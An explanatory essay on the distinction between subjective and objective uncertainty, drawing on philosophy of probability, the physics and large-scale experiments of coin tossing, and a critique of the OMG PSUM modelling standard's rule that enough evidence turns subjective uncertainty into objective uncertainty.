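# Subjective and objective uncertainty: when evidence turns an agent's confidence into a fact about the world

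## Uncertainty in the observer and uncertainty in the world

Subjective uncertainty is relative to what a particular agent (a person, group or machine) has observed or worked out. People attribute objective uncertainty to things whose existence and nature do not depend on any observer. A traveller who has not looked at the timetable has subjective uncertainty about the next train. Physicists who hold that nothing fixes in advance when a radium atom will decay attribute objective uncertainty to the atom.

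Anyone who models agents and their beliefs has to decide whether each number represents subjective or objective uncertainty. One international modelling standard has a rule that enough evidence can turn subjective uncertainty into objective uncertainty. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "objective" means, and people use the word in several ways.

### Two concepts under one word

The ambiguity is as old as mathematical probability. The philosopher Ian Hacking dated the modern concept of probability to about 1660, the period of Pascal and Fermat's letters on games of chance. In a passage quoted in Bradley's *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, he called the concept "Janus faced". One side is statistical and concerns the laws of chance processes, while the other concerns reasonable degrees of belief, including beliefs with no statistical basis.

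Suárez, in *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, follows Hacking's history to Leibniz, who found the same split in the idea of possibility. "It is possible that the child rode the bicycle" is about what the speaker knows, while "It is possible for the child to ride the bicycle" is about the child and the bicycle. Leibniz could therefore call outcomes equally probable either because nobody can find a reason to expect one over another or because nothing in the physical set-up makes one easier to bring about.

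The logician Rudolf Carnap made a related distinction in 1945. His "probability₁" is degree of confirmation, a logical relation between a hypothesis and the evidence for it, and his "probability₂" is the long-run relative frequency of a property. Neither is an agent's degree of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three concepts: the support that evidence gives to a statement, an agent's confidence in it, and a physical probability that holds "independently of what anyone thinks".

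Bradley uses a pair of weather forecasters to argue that probability statements do more than report confidence. One gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.8. If each were only reporting a state of mind, both reports could be true and the forecasters would not be disagreeing. Evidently they do disagree, so they must be trying to describe something beyond their own beliefs. The example leaves open whether there is any such thing for them to be right about.

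### Six terms

A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. A *chance* is a probability that people take to be a feature of the world, such as the probability of roughly 0.0004 that a given radium atom decays within a year. Philosophers dispute whether any chances exist apart from belief. A *frequency* is the share of cases in which an event occurs, either in a counted set or in the long run, so 52 heads in 100 tosses is a frequency of 0.52. *Evidence* is whatever an agent has observed or worked out that bears on a statement, such as a glimpse of the coin before the toss.

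*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them.

*Weight of evidence* is the amount of evidence behind a credence, regardless of which way that evidence points. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates this with an unfamiliar coin. Someone who has flipped it a handful of times and someone who has flipped it a thousand times may both assign a probability of 1/2 to heads on the next flip, but the second person has much more evidence about whether the coin is biased.

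A formula makes the difference visible. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, divide the variance of a prediction, a measure of its spread, into two parts:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

Here y is the next flip (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and θ is the coin's unknown long-run frequency of heads. The term E[Var(y | θ)] is the variance that would remain even for someone who knew θ, and Var(E[y | θ]) is the variance that comes from not knowing it. For an observer who has seen no flips and thinks every value of θ equally likely, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.083 comes from not knowing θ. After the observer sees 500 heads and 500 tails, their credence in heads is still 1/2 and the total variance is still 0.25, but only about 0.00025 of it comes from not knowing θ. A single head would have raised the observer's credence from 1/2 to 2/3 before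 the thousand flips, but would raise it only from 0.5 to 0.5005 after them.

### The coin toss

Most people who give a tossed coin a probability of 1/2 are relying on symmetry. The coin has two faces and nobody knows a reason to expect one rather than the other, so each gets the same probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference.

Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, point out that this reasoning leaves out the motion. They consider how thick a coin must be to land on its edge one time in three. The answer attributed to John von Neumann, 0.354 of the diameter, is correct if every orientation in space is equally likely. But a coin that spins end over end passes through only a circle of orientations, so the answer becomes 0.577. Both answers rely on symmetry, and only the physics of the toss determines which symmetry is relevant.

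The mathematician Joseph Keller worked out the simplest case in 1986. Suppose a coin leaves the hand heads up with upward speed u, spinning end over end at ω radians per second. It returns to the same height after 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. By then it has turned through 2uω/g radians, and it shows heads if the cosine of that angle is positive. Speed and spin therefore determine the result. On a chart of u against ω, heads and tails form alternating bands that get thinner as the toss gets more vigorous. No one repeats a launch exactly, and for a hard toss the small differences between launches spread across many bands, about half of them heads. Keller proved that the toss becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin.

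Real coins also wobble. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery added the wobble in 2007. Picture an arrow that sticks out of the face on top at the start. In free flight, without air resistance, the coin's angular momentum keeps one direction, and the arrow circles around that direction at a constant angle ψ. The upward part of the arrow is

cos²ψ + sin²ψ · cos θ

where θ now stands for the arrow's position on its circle. While this sum is positive, the starting face is up. Because cos²ψ is positive unless ψ is exactly 90°, it lifts the whole curve, and the starting face spends more than half of the cycle on top. If the catch comes at an effectively random point in the cycle, the probability that the coin lands as it started is

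p = 1/2 + (1/π) · arcsin(cot²ψ)

for ψ between 45° and 135°, and 1 outside that range. By the arithmetic in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026), a tutorial from a statistics blog, an angle of 80° gives 0.510 and an angle of 60° gives 0.608. Diaconis and colleagues measured the angle in 27 high-speed recordings of human flips and arrived at about 0.51.

They also estimated that a proper test would need about 250,000 tosses, as Eric-Jan Wagenmakers recalls in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started*. Wagenmakers and a group of volunteers made more than that. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, report 350,757 flips by 48 people, using coins of 44 kinds. Each person chose a random starting side for a run of about 100 flips, caught the coin in the hand,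 recorded how it landed, and began the next flip from that side, all on camera.

The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, and heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.0%. The same-side share varied between people, from 48.7% to 60.1%, and the bias shrank with practice. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that 10,000 flips might be enough to remove nearly all of it. The flippers knew the hypothesis, so some could in principle have influenced their results, but the same-side share is still 50.6% without the four people whose share was above 53%.

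The 2007 estimate and the 2023 count are almost the same number, but the evidence for the count is much stronger. The 51% estimate was a reasonable guess based on 27 recordings and a formula. After a third of a million flips, it is hard to doubt that the true figure, for people like those who flipped the coins, is a little above a half.

### Which number is in the world?

People watching the same coin toss can reasonably give different probabilities for heads. Someone who did not see which side was up at the start should say 1/2. If p is the probability that the coin lands with its starting side up, and either starting side is equally likely, the probability of heads is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for any p. Someone who saw heads on top should say about 0.508, and Bartoš and colleagues calculate that betting with this knowledge would earn an average profit of 19 dollars on 1,000 one-dollar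 bets. A friend of the person tossing might reasonably say anything from 0.49 to 0.60. An observer who had measured the launch and the moment of the catch precisely enough could say almost 0 or almost 1.

All of these people may be reasoning well, and most of their numbers are facts about the world when read as shares of tosses. Half of the recorded flips came up heads, 50.8% landed as they started, and one volunteer's coins did so 60.1% of the time. Anyone who watches the videos and counts will get these results. But each figure describes a collection of tosses, and the toss in front of the observers could belong to many collections at once. The frequencies are objective, but the choice of which one to treat as the probability of *this* toss depends on the information the observer has.

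Bradley discusses a stricter test from Christian List and Marcus Pivato, who call a probability purely epistemic, meaning a matter of somebody's knowledge, if it becomes 0 or 1 given the entire past of the world. For a coin about to land in the hand, Newtonian mechanics makes every probability above purely epistemic. Bradley thinks the test is incomplete, because an agent could know the whole past and still be unsure of the laws of nature. Bradley instead requires a chance to stay the same when one adds any truth about the past. The coin's probabilities fail this test too, since the 1/2 changes to 0.508 when somebody learns the starting side, and the 0.508 changes again when somebody measures the launch. A radium atom's 0.0004 would pass, at least on standard quantum mechanics, because no fact about the atom's history would alter it.

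### Whose uncertainty, and can anyone reduce it?

Engineers and statisticians mostly use the terms *epistemic* and *aleatory* (from the Latin for dice) rather than subjective and objective. Epistemic uncertainty is due to missing knowledge, which more information could reduce. Aleatory uncertainty is due to variability in the process itself, which more information about that process would not remove. These terms classify uncertainty by whether anyone can reduce it, while subjective and objective classify it by whose it is, so the two pairs are not synonyms.

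| | Epistemic: more information could reduce it | Aleatory: more information could not |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjective:** relative to one agent | A player's 1/2 for a coin already lying under someone's hand | A physicist's credence of 0.0004 that one radium atom decays this year |
| **Objective:** attributed to things apart from any observer | The 50.8% same-side share in human tosses, each of which a precise measurement could have predicted | The atom's chance of decay, on standard quantum mechanics |

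The physicist's credence and the same-side share show that whether a probability is subjective is a separate question from whether more evidence could reduce the uncertainty. The credence is subjective, since a colleague who knew nothing of radium would have a different one, yet no further study of the atom would sharpen it. The same-side share is objective, but a good enough camera could resolve the doubt about any one toss.

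Even the line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty depends on who draws it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. By that definition, a coin toss is aleatory in a textbook exercise and epistemic in a laboratory. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) says that aleatoric uncertainty has "morphed" into epistemic uncertainty once somebody knows the coin's full physical state. Here, better information shows that uncertainty which seemed to belong to the process comes from the observer's lack of measurements, which is roughly the reverse of the standard's rule.

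Haußmann and colleagues accept this for coins and dice but think it has a limit. In standard quantum mechanics, radioactive decay is random by physical law, and no richer model would make it deterministic. The word "aleatory" therefore covers both uncertainty that a modeller has chosen not to reduce and uncertainty that, if the theory is right, nobody could reduce.

### A digit of pi

Tossing a coin is a physical process that varies from one run to the next. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, describes a case that may lack such variation. A computer program prints either 1 or 0, and the user does not know how it works. It might use a source of random noise, or it might calculate the 10,000th digit of pi in binary.

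A user who has to guess has the same credence, 1/2, in both cases. If the program uses noise, repeated runs will give different results, and the user can measure their frequency. If it calculates the digit, every run gives the same answer. Mathematics determines that answer, so the only chance one could assign to it is 0 or 1. The user's 1/2 is still a good credence, but it describes only the user's situation. The user could reduce this uncertainty by calculation, without any new observation of the world.

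### Four senses of "becoming objective"

Someone who claims that an uncertainty has become objective may mean any of four things, labelled *settled*, *matched*, *agreed* and *stable* in the later sections.

An uncertainty is settled when somebody answers the question. When an observer sees how the coin landed, their credence of 1/2 in heads becomes 1 or 0. Calculating the digit of pi has the same effect. The answer is objective, but anyone who knows it has no uncertainty left to classify as objective or subjective.

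A credence is matched when it equals the chance or the frequency. Somebody who has read the coin study and sees heads on top can adopt a credence of 0.508 in heads and still have almost no idea how this toss will land. The usual reason for wanting a match, which Fowlie gives, is that a person's credence should equal the long-run frequency of an outcome if the person knows that frequency, knows nothing else that bears on the outcome, and has no reason to treat one run differently from another. With the digit, the only values to match are 0 and 1, so a person whose credence matches is also certain of the correct answer.

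Observers agree when their credences converge. Two people might start at 0.5 and 0.6 for whether a certain student's coin will land as it started, watch the same few thousand tosses, and finish close together. They can also agree without any such evidence. Two people who have never calculated the digit will both say 1/2. A roomful of people who had never heard of the wobble would probably all say 1/2 for a coin they had seen start heads up, and they would be slightly wrong.

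A credence is stable when further evidence no longer changes it. The statistician Karl Pearson tossed a coin 24,000 times and got 12,012 tails, after which one more toss could hardly have changed anyone's estimate. But Bartoš and colleagues note that Pearson's figures cannot test for a same-side bias, and seeing which side faced up before the next toss would still justify moving from 1/2 to 0.508 for that side. So a credence can be stable against one sort of evidence and not another. Coin tosses would never change a credence of 1/2 about the digit of pi, but running the right program would show what the digit is.

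## How a software-modelling standard states the rule

OMG's *Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling (PSUM)* (2024) includes the rule that enough evidence can turn subjective uncertainty into objective uncertainty. OMG, the Object Management Group, is a non-profit consortium of technology companies, government agencies and universities that has produced standards for the computer industry since 1989. The best known is probably UML, a language of diagrams for designing software. The PSUM document is dated December 2024, while the catalogue entry for OMG's *Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling* (2025) lists June 2025 as the publication date.

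Design models usually present what a system does as certain. An engineer writes that a security system starts monitoring the doors when the owner switches it on, and the diagram has no way to record doubt about whether it will. PSUM is a *metamodel*, a vocabulary of the things a model may contain and the ways they may connect, and it is meant to let models record such doubt. In a belief-based model, each statement about the system is held by somebody, who has grounds for it and may be more or less sure of it.

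### The parts of a belief-based model

Most of PSUM's vocabulary comes from the U-Model, which Zhang, Selic and colleagues presented in *Understanding Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016). Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software controls physical equipment, such as warehouse cranes. The paper's running example is a Cisco videoconferencing system whose test engineers believe that a call to another system connects 70% of the time.

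The engineers are the *belief agent*. A community, an animal or a computer can also be one if it can act on its beliefs. The engineers' *belief* is their idea of how the system behaves, and a *belief statement* is any explicit version of that idea, such as a sentence, a diagram or a test script. OMG requires every belief in a PSUM model to have at least one belief statement.

The *evidence* is the record of 100 test calls from the past week. In both the U-Model and PSUM, evidence is objective, meaning that it records something that really happened or is the conclusion of a formal chain of reasoning. It may still leave room for doubt. OMG lists four types: observation or experiment, the results of theorem proving, inference from data, and common knowledge. A belief can also rest on personal experience, which OMG treats separately from evidence, or on another belief, but it cannot rest on itself,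 even through a chain of other beliefs.

A *source of indeterminacy* is whatever leaves the truth of the statement open. In the example, a caller may enter an incomplete name or number. Zhang and colleagues class this as non-determinism, which covers both things nobody can predict in practice and things that are inherently unpredictable. Other possible sources are missing information and information that is too coarse.

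The *uncertainty* is whether a call will connect, and its *measurement* is the 70% probability. OMG also accepts other measures, such as an opinion in subjective logic, a calculus with a separate entry for uncertainty. PSUM adds a *history*, which stores the changes to an uncertainty over time. In OMG's smart home example, the engineers give a 10% probability that the system fails to start monitoring the doors and windows, and later lower it to 2%.

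The U-Model uses the 70% twice, to measure the engineers' uncertainty and to measure the source of indeterminacy, the callers' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues call the first kind of measurement subjective. The second use is a little loose, since mistakes can spoil at most 30% of calls if 70% connect.

The U-Model provides no way for the number to switch between its subjective and objective roles. The diagrams shade subjective concepts and leave objective ones white, and this classification applies to the concept rather than to individual cases. Uncertainty is always the state of some agent, however much that agent has learned. The agent's awareness can change, since the engineers may have useful knowledge without realising it, and then realise it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that more information does not necessarily reduce uncertainty, and that the strength of a belief does not show whether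 it is true, since many people were once absolutely certain that the Earth was flat.

The researchers tried out the U-Model with two companies, a Spanish maker of automated warehouses and a Swedish firm that uses sensors to track players of bandy, a sport related to ice hockey. Across 38 use cases they found 409 uncertainties, 205 of them about whether some event would occur. When they used the model to review the companies' requirements, they identified 61.5% more uncertainties on average. This is fairly good evidence that the vocabulary helps people notice what they are unsure of. The trial gives no evidence about how beliefs respond to data, because the companies had no exact probabilities yet and the validation left out the concepts of belief and belief agent.

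### Clause 11.5

Clause 11.5 of OMG's PSUM defines two *uncertainty perspectives*, subjective and objective, which are used to label individual uncertainties. The subjective perspective refers to "information existing within some agency", which that agency has observed or worked out. The objective perspective refers to phenomena and concepts that do not depend on any observer. The rule is that if an uncertainty is fully reducible, "it is possible to transit from subjective to objective when having enough evidence".

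The two definitions describe different kinds of thing, since information is something an agent has and a phenomenon is something in the world. The engineers' call log is information about the video system, and more calls would improve that information without turning it into the video system. OMG also defines uncertainty itself as a deficiency of information or knowledge. A deficiency of knowledge has to be somebody's, so it is hard to see what an uncertainty independent of every agent would be.

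The word "perspective" suggests a milder interpretation, in which the label records how the modeller views an uncertainty. A modeller could describe the same unreliable connection as a gap in the engineers' knowledge or as a property of the system. But the modeller would not need any evidence to switch between those descriptions.

Read literally, the rule covers only fully reducible uncertainties and leaves open whether others can change too. The condition would have no purpose if they could, so the natural reading is that only fully reducible ones can change. The rule is binding, but it is written only in English. OMG wrote the constraints a page earlier in both English and a formal language that software can check, so a tool can reject a model that breaks them. A tool has no comparable way to check whether a change of perspective had enough evidence behind it.

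### Which uncertainties qualify

OMG defines three levels of reducibility. An uncertainty is fully reducible if additional information can reduce it to full certainty, partially reducible if additional information can partly reduce it, and irreducible if nothing can reduce it. Two constraints require aleatory uncertainty to be irreducible and epistemic uncertainty to be partially or fully reducible. So under the rule, only epistemic uncertainty can change from subjective to objective.

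The engineers with their 100 test calls can ask at least three questions, and the constraints treat them differently.

| Question | Nature | Reducibility | Can it become objective under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the 37th test call connect? | Epistemic | Full: the log has the answer | Yes |
| Will the next call connect, if calls fail at random? | Aleatory | None | No |
| What share of calls connects in the long run? | Epistemic | Partial: more calls narrow the range | No |

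The 70% is an estimate of the long-run share of calls that connect, and the engineers use it as their credence about the next call. Suppose that 70 of the 100 test calls connected and that each call has the same independent probability of success. By the usual approximation, the long-run share is then probably between 61% and 79%. If 7,000 of 10,000 calls had connected, the range would be about 69.1% to 70.9%. More calls would narrow it further, but no finite number would reduce it to a single value, so the engineers can never be as certain of the long-run share as OMG's definition requires.

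The variance formula from the coin example separates the two questions. Suppose someone starts out thinking every long-run share is equally likely. After 100 test calls, the variance of the next call is about 0.21, and only 0.002 of that comes from not knowing the share. After 10,000 calls, the part that comes from not knowing the share falls to 0.00002, while the total is still about 0.21.

If calls fail at random, the U-Model's own example can never qualify. This seriously limits a modelling standard, because many of the uncertainties engineers want to record are of this kind.

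An engineer could reply that the calls do not really fail at random, because somebody who watched a caller type half a name would know that the call was going to fail. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued that whether an uncertainty counts as aleatory depends on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and here there is one. If typing errors were the only cause of failure, the engineers could remove all their uncertainty about the next call by watching the caller type. But they would then know an objective fact about that one call, and their confidence would be 0% or 100% instead of 70%.

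The remaining questions are like the one about the 37th call, where an engineer is subjectively uncertain before reading the log and certain afterwards. If "enough evidence" means enough for full certainty, the uncertainty becomes objective only when it no longer exists.

The label could change earlier, while some doubt remains, but the modeller would then need to know how much doubt is acceptable. PSUM defines types of evidence and a measure for the degree of uncertainty, but it has no measure of the amount of evidence and no threshold for acceptable doubt. In the smart home, one engineer could accept the fall from 10% to 2% as enough and another could insist on 0.1%, and both would be following the standard. OMG also leaves open whether the label should change back if the log turns out to be faulty.

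### Two sensors and one obstacle

A worked example in PSUM's annex breaks one of the constraints above. A car has two sensors that watch the road ahead, and only one sensor's measurements indicate an obstacle. OMG models each sensor as a belief agent with its own belief statement, and gives each statement an uncertainty due to the sensor's imprecision.

OMG classes these two uncertainties as aleatory because they have physical causes in the sensors and their surroundings. It also classes them as partially reducible because more information, for example from additional sensors, would help. The constraint in clause 11.1 doesn't allow an uncertainty to be both. The example is in an annex that is only illustrative, so the constraint takes precedence, and a tool that enforced it would have to reject the example.

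Each classification makes sense for a different question. Nobody can remove the noise from a radar reading once it has been taken. But if several readings have independent errors, their average has a smaller error than any one of them, so more readings reduce the uncertainty about whether there is an obstacle. The annex uses one entry for both questions where it needs two, just as "the 70%" can refer to the next call or to the long-run share.

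The car's controller, which has to decide whether to brake, is also uncertain because the two sensors conflict. OMG classes this uncertainty as epistemic and only partially reducible, since the sensors remain imprecise. None of the three uncertainties in the example is fully reducible, so none could become objective under the rule. Yet whether there is an obstacle on the road is a clear example of a fact that does not depend on any observer.

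Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying uncertainty representation*, model a similar case without the conflict. They treat the noise in a car's camera as aleatory, meaning that more data cannot eliminate it. They have separate entries for the imperfect object-recognition software, which more training data would improve, and for poor images caused by dust or an obstructed view, which a better camera position would partly fix.

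Nobody seems to have raised the rule or the annex with OMG through its public issue list. In January 2026 the list for *Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling* had eight entries, on matters such as the licence, the spelling of "artifact", fonts and the name of the risk element.

### What "enough evidence" could mean

The four senses of "becoming objective" give four ways to make the rule work, and each has something in its favour.

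Suppose first that OMG means *settled*. This fits the condition of full reducibility exactly, because information can settle a fully reducible uncertainty. Readers of the model would then learn from the changed label that the answer to a question is on record and that anyone can check it. That is useful, but a modeller could convey the same thing by deleting the uncertainty and citing the log.

On the *matched* reading, the engineers' credence of 0.7 becomes objective when it equals the real connection rate. A hundred calls make a rough match likely. But an engineer could also guess 0.7 without making any calls and be right, and neither the guesser nor the engineers who made the calls would know that the match was exact. The U-Model is well suited to representing a match because it has one measurement for the source of indeterminacy and another for the agent's uncertainty. Evidence can bring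 the second number close to the first, but the first still describes the system and the second still describes the engineers, so neither has changed category.

*Agreed* would mean that people who started with different opinions, say the test engineers and the network engineers, reach the same figure after reading the same log. OMG's definition of the objective perspective is stricter, since it requires independence from any observing agent. People can agree on something false, as believers in a flat Earth did. However, OMG counts common knowledge as a type of evidence, so in PSUM the fact that nearly everyone accepts a claim can be part of the case for it.

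The *stable* reading is probably closest to what an engineer would mean by "enough evidence". After 100 calls, one more failure lowers the observed share from 70% to 69.3%. After 10,000 calls, it lowers the share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so there is little reason to keep testing. The stability lasts only while the system stays the same, so a software update could end it. PSUM allows for this by letting a belief have a duration, the period for which the agent considers it valid.

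The two halves of the rule suggest different readings. "Enough evidence" fits an estimate that can become stable, such as the long-run connection rate, but uncertainty about that rate is not fully reducible. "Fully reducible" fits a settled question, such as the result of the 37th call, but a single look at the log answers it, so there is no accumulation of evidence to which "enough" could apply.

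### How modellers use the labels

Engineers who want to apply the label have few precedents. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2025), a survey preprint, compares the categories in 17 works on uncertainty in software and cyber-physical systems, and only PSUM has a category for perspective. Other fields have used the distinction. Zhang and colleagues mention that ethics classifies uncertainties as subjective or objective, but they did not build such a classification into the U-Model.

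Mäkelburg and colleagues adopt the perspective category and PSUM's levels of reducibility in their own model, adding the level "unknown" for cases where nobody can tell. They explain perspective by whether people can identify an uncertainty by analysing data or only through personal observation. This distinction concerns how people discover an uncertainty. It does not match OMG's, because the engineers' 70% comes from analysing data and is still information that an agent has.

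The most detailed application extends SysML v2, OMG's language for modelling systems of hardware, software and people. In *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2*, Zhang, Li and Yue (2026) added PSUM's concepts to the language as tags that a modeller attaches to elements of a design. They applied the tags to seven existing models, including a cruise control, a drone, a vehicle and a mining ship from an online game. The models total 3,685 lines, and the team marked 115 elements in them as uncertain. Of these, 76 are transitions between system states, 29 are messages, nine are actions and one is an attribute.

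Every perspective tag in the case studies' printed code is "subjective", and no printed example changes from one perspective to the other. The tables sort the 115 uncertainties by type of element but don't count them by perspective. The case studies therefore show that modellers can attach the label, but they give no example of the rule being applied.

One printed example is the diameter of a vehicle's wheels, which the original model fixed at 33 inches. Because manufacturing, wear and driving conditions all affect the real diameter, the team replaced this figure with a range from 32.505 to 33.495 inches and marked the uncertainty as aleatory and subjective. Differences between tyres are physical and do not depend on the observer, so the uncertainty is arguably objective by OMG's definition. The "subjective" tag makes more sense if it means that the range is the modeller's own assumption.

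Zhang and colleagues explain the label most clearly in their cruise control example. The software waits for a signal from the radar before deciding whether to accelerate or brake, but an obstruction may block the radar and stop the signal from arriving. They class the uncertainty about this step as subjective because it rests on the modeller's expertise rather than concrete evidence, and add that it could shift to objective "once all supporting evidence becomes available".

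This differs from OMG's rule in two ways. It requires all the evidence, not just enough of it. The uncertainty is also only partially reducible, because an obstruction could block the backup sensors too. On the natural reading of OMG's rule, such uncertainty could not shift from subjective to objective.

The meaning of "subjective" has also changed. For OMG, information is subjective if an agent holds it as a result of observation or reasoning, which covers well-supported beliefs as well as guesses. In the SysML work, "subjective" means based on judgement without data. By that definition the video engineers' 70% was objective from the start, because they had 100 test calls behind it, although the same measurement is subjective in the U-Model. The new meaning is practical, because a safety engineer would want to know which numbers in a design come from tests and which from somebody's experience.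 But it only describes the grounds for a number. Whether a 70% connection rate is a fact about the world does not depend on whether somebody measured it or guessed it.

The SysML extension also omits two parts of PSUM needed to represent a change of perspective. It has no belief agent, on the grounds that the modeller always plays that role, so a model cannot show that an uncertainty is subjective for one engineer and not for another. It leaves history to supporting tools such as databases, so if a modeller replaced "subjective" with "objective", the model itself would not record the change or the evidence for it.

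OMG itself similarly lets a tool conform to PSUM at a lower level without the belief part, and the tool's users can then label an uncertainty subjective without recording whose it is.

### From an open event to a badly recorded fact

In some cases an uncertainty changes in the opposite direction. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) discusses software in which several AI agents built on large language models work together. Its main case is a system that helps doctors interpret ultrasound scans of the heart. The paper divides uncertainty into *epistemological* and *ontological*. Epistemological uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and better data or reasoning could reduce it. Ontological uncertainty comes from the system or its surroundings and would remain even with complete information. These categories closely resemble the subjective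 and objective perspectives.

They argue that ontological uncertainty can become epistemological with time. The outcome of a future event may not be settled yet. Once the event has happened, there is a fact about it, but people may have recorded that fact badly or misunderstood it.

Suppose that the video calls do fail at random. Before a call, nobody can know whether it will connect. Afterwards it either has or has not connected, but if the logging software crashed, the engineers still do not know which. Their credence can stay at 0.7 throughout. The end of the call has turned their uncertainty about an open event into uncertainty about a past fact, without any new evidence.

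If an engineer then finds a backup of the log, the question is settled. OMG's rule describes this last step best. The call has gone through three stages: open, past but unknown, and known. People could call it objective in the first stage, because the outcome depended on the system and not on anybody's ignorance, and again in the last, because the answer is on record. OMG's rule uses one label for these two meanings, which makes the last stage look like a return to the first.

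PSUM would have trouble recording the whole sequence. When the call ends, its uncertainty changes from aleatory to epistemic and from irreducible to reducible. PSUM's history stores changes to an uncertainty's measurements, perspective, pattern and effect, but its definition does not include changes to nature (aleatory or epistemic) or reducibility. To record those changes, a modeller would have to create a second uncertainty for the finished call.

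Zhang and colleagues also address how much evidence is enough. Their framework uses PSUM to represent each uncertainty, which passes through states such as "detected", "characterized" and "mitigated" as evidence comes in. An uncertainty becomes "resolved" when the evidence has brought its severity and risk down to an acceptable level, which a policy can define as a threshold. If somebody has to decide while doubt remains, the uncertainty becomes "expired", and the record links it to the decision. If the risk stays too high, the uncertainty becomes "escalated" and goes to a person or a more senior agent. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the framework with examples from the heart-scan system but give no measurements of how well it works.

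In one example, a newborn's scan lacks some measurements of blood flow, and the system suggests a particular heart defect with a belief score of 0.72, below the threshold for a definite diagnosis. If the hospital lowered that threshold, the uncertainty could count as resolved at the same score, even though neither the baby's heart nor the evidence had changed.

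## Arguments about whether chance exists apart from belief

The modelling standard's rule assumes that some uncertainties do not depend on any observer. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether any probability is independent of observers. Some think all probabilities are credences. Others think atoms, and perhaps coins, have chances regardless of what anyone believes. A third group looks for objectivity in how a credence behaves or in the evidence behind it.

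### Only credences

In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that the odds at which people would bet show how strongly they believe something, and that anyone who bets consistently has credences that obey the laws of probability. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti concluded that there is no other kind of probability. As Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, recounts, he compared belief in objective probability to belief in fairies and witches. His argument runs roughly like this:

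1. Credences about outcomes account for everything people do with "unknown chances", including learning from a run of results.
2. Nobody should believe in a thing that accounts for nothing further.
3. So nobody should believe in chances.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Suppose someone about to watch two tosses of an unfamiliar coin has a credence of 1/3 in two heads, 1/3 in two tails, and 1/6 in each of the mixed orders. Their credence that the first toss lands heads is 1/2, and if it does, their credence in a second head rises to 2/3. This person learns about the coin by watching it, and we can describe their credences without referring to a chance. Their credences are *exchangeable*, which means that their credence in a sequence depends on the number of heads and tails but not on the order. De Finetti proved that someone with exchangeable credences about sequences of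 any length reasons exactly like someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing heads.

Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, thinks de Finetti's view explains why an equal number of heads and tails is evidence that the chance of heads is near 1/2, which believers in chance find difficult to explain. In the paper's example, God creates a world with real chances by turning a dial to set the chance of heads, and then separately decides how each coin lands. Unless the dial is at 0 or 1, any sequence of results is compatible with any setting. A believer in chance therefore has to add a rule that connects the results to the setting, whereas de Finetti derives the rule from a symmetry in people's credences.

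Ordinary science poses a problem for the view that chance doesn't exist apart from belief. Radium-227 has a half-life of about 42 minutes. If there are no chances, it seems that the atoms have no half-life, or that their half-life varies from person to person. Schwarz calls the strict version of de Finetti's view an error theory because it makes many scientific statements false.

Schwarz proposes a milder version. A person can have credences about pairs, each consisting of a sequence of outcomes and a value for the chance. The chance value is a kind of bookkeeping, since the person's credences about outcomes already determine how they should spread their credence over the possible values. People can still use it to say most of what they want to say. They can believe that they might be wrong about the half-life. They can also deny that the half-life would change if people's beliefs changed,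 because nothing in their credences about atoms connects decay to belief.

A problem remains if two scientists start with very different credences, see the same data, and write textbooks giving half-lives of 42 minutes and 42 years. Schwarz admits that the second scientist seems objectively wrong, and suggests that reason requires certain starting credences and rules out others. This gives the right answer, but it departs sharply from de Finetti, who did not think that reason picks out a correct starting point. If it does, the objectivity comes from the standards of reason and not from the symmetry.

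The symmetry is also doubtful. After sixteen tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, most people would expect the pattern to continue, but a person with exchangeable credences, which disregard the order of the tosses, ignores it. Schwarz answers that limited minds need the symmetry even if ideal reasoners would not. Fifty tosses have 2⁵⁰ possible outcomes, about 1.1 quadrillion, and no brain could store a credence for each. It could easily store two numbers that describe a spread of credence over the possible values of a single "chance". Schwarz conjectures that brains do something like this, and that chances seem real because of it. Even if the conjecture is right, it does not count for much against chance, because brains presumably store information about furniture compactly too, and that is no reason to think tables are an illusion.

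Sumpter rejects an assumption that both sides share, that beliefs are separate from the world, whether or not the world contains chances. This objection comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who thought that nobody could make sense of a world wholly separate from the concepts people use to describe it. Sumpter's example is a football fan who has a credence of 0.1 that the next shot is a goal, and who wants to compare it with the objective probability. If "objective probability" refers to the actual shot, it is 0 or 1. If it refers to a class of similar shots, somebody has to choose the class, and the fan is then comparing one model with another. If nobody chooses a class, there is no number to compare with. Sumpter concludes that there is no gap between belief and world to close, and that the fan's belief is already about an objective world.

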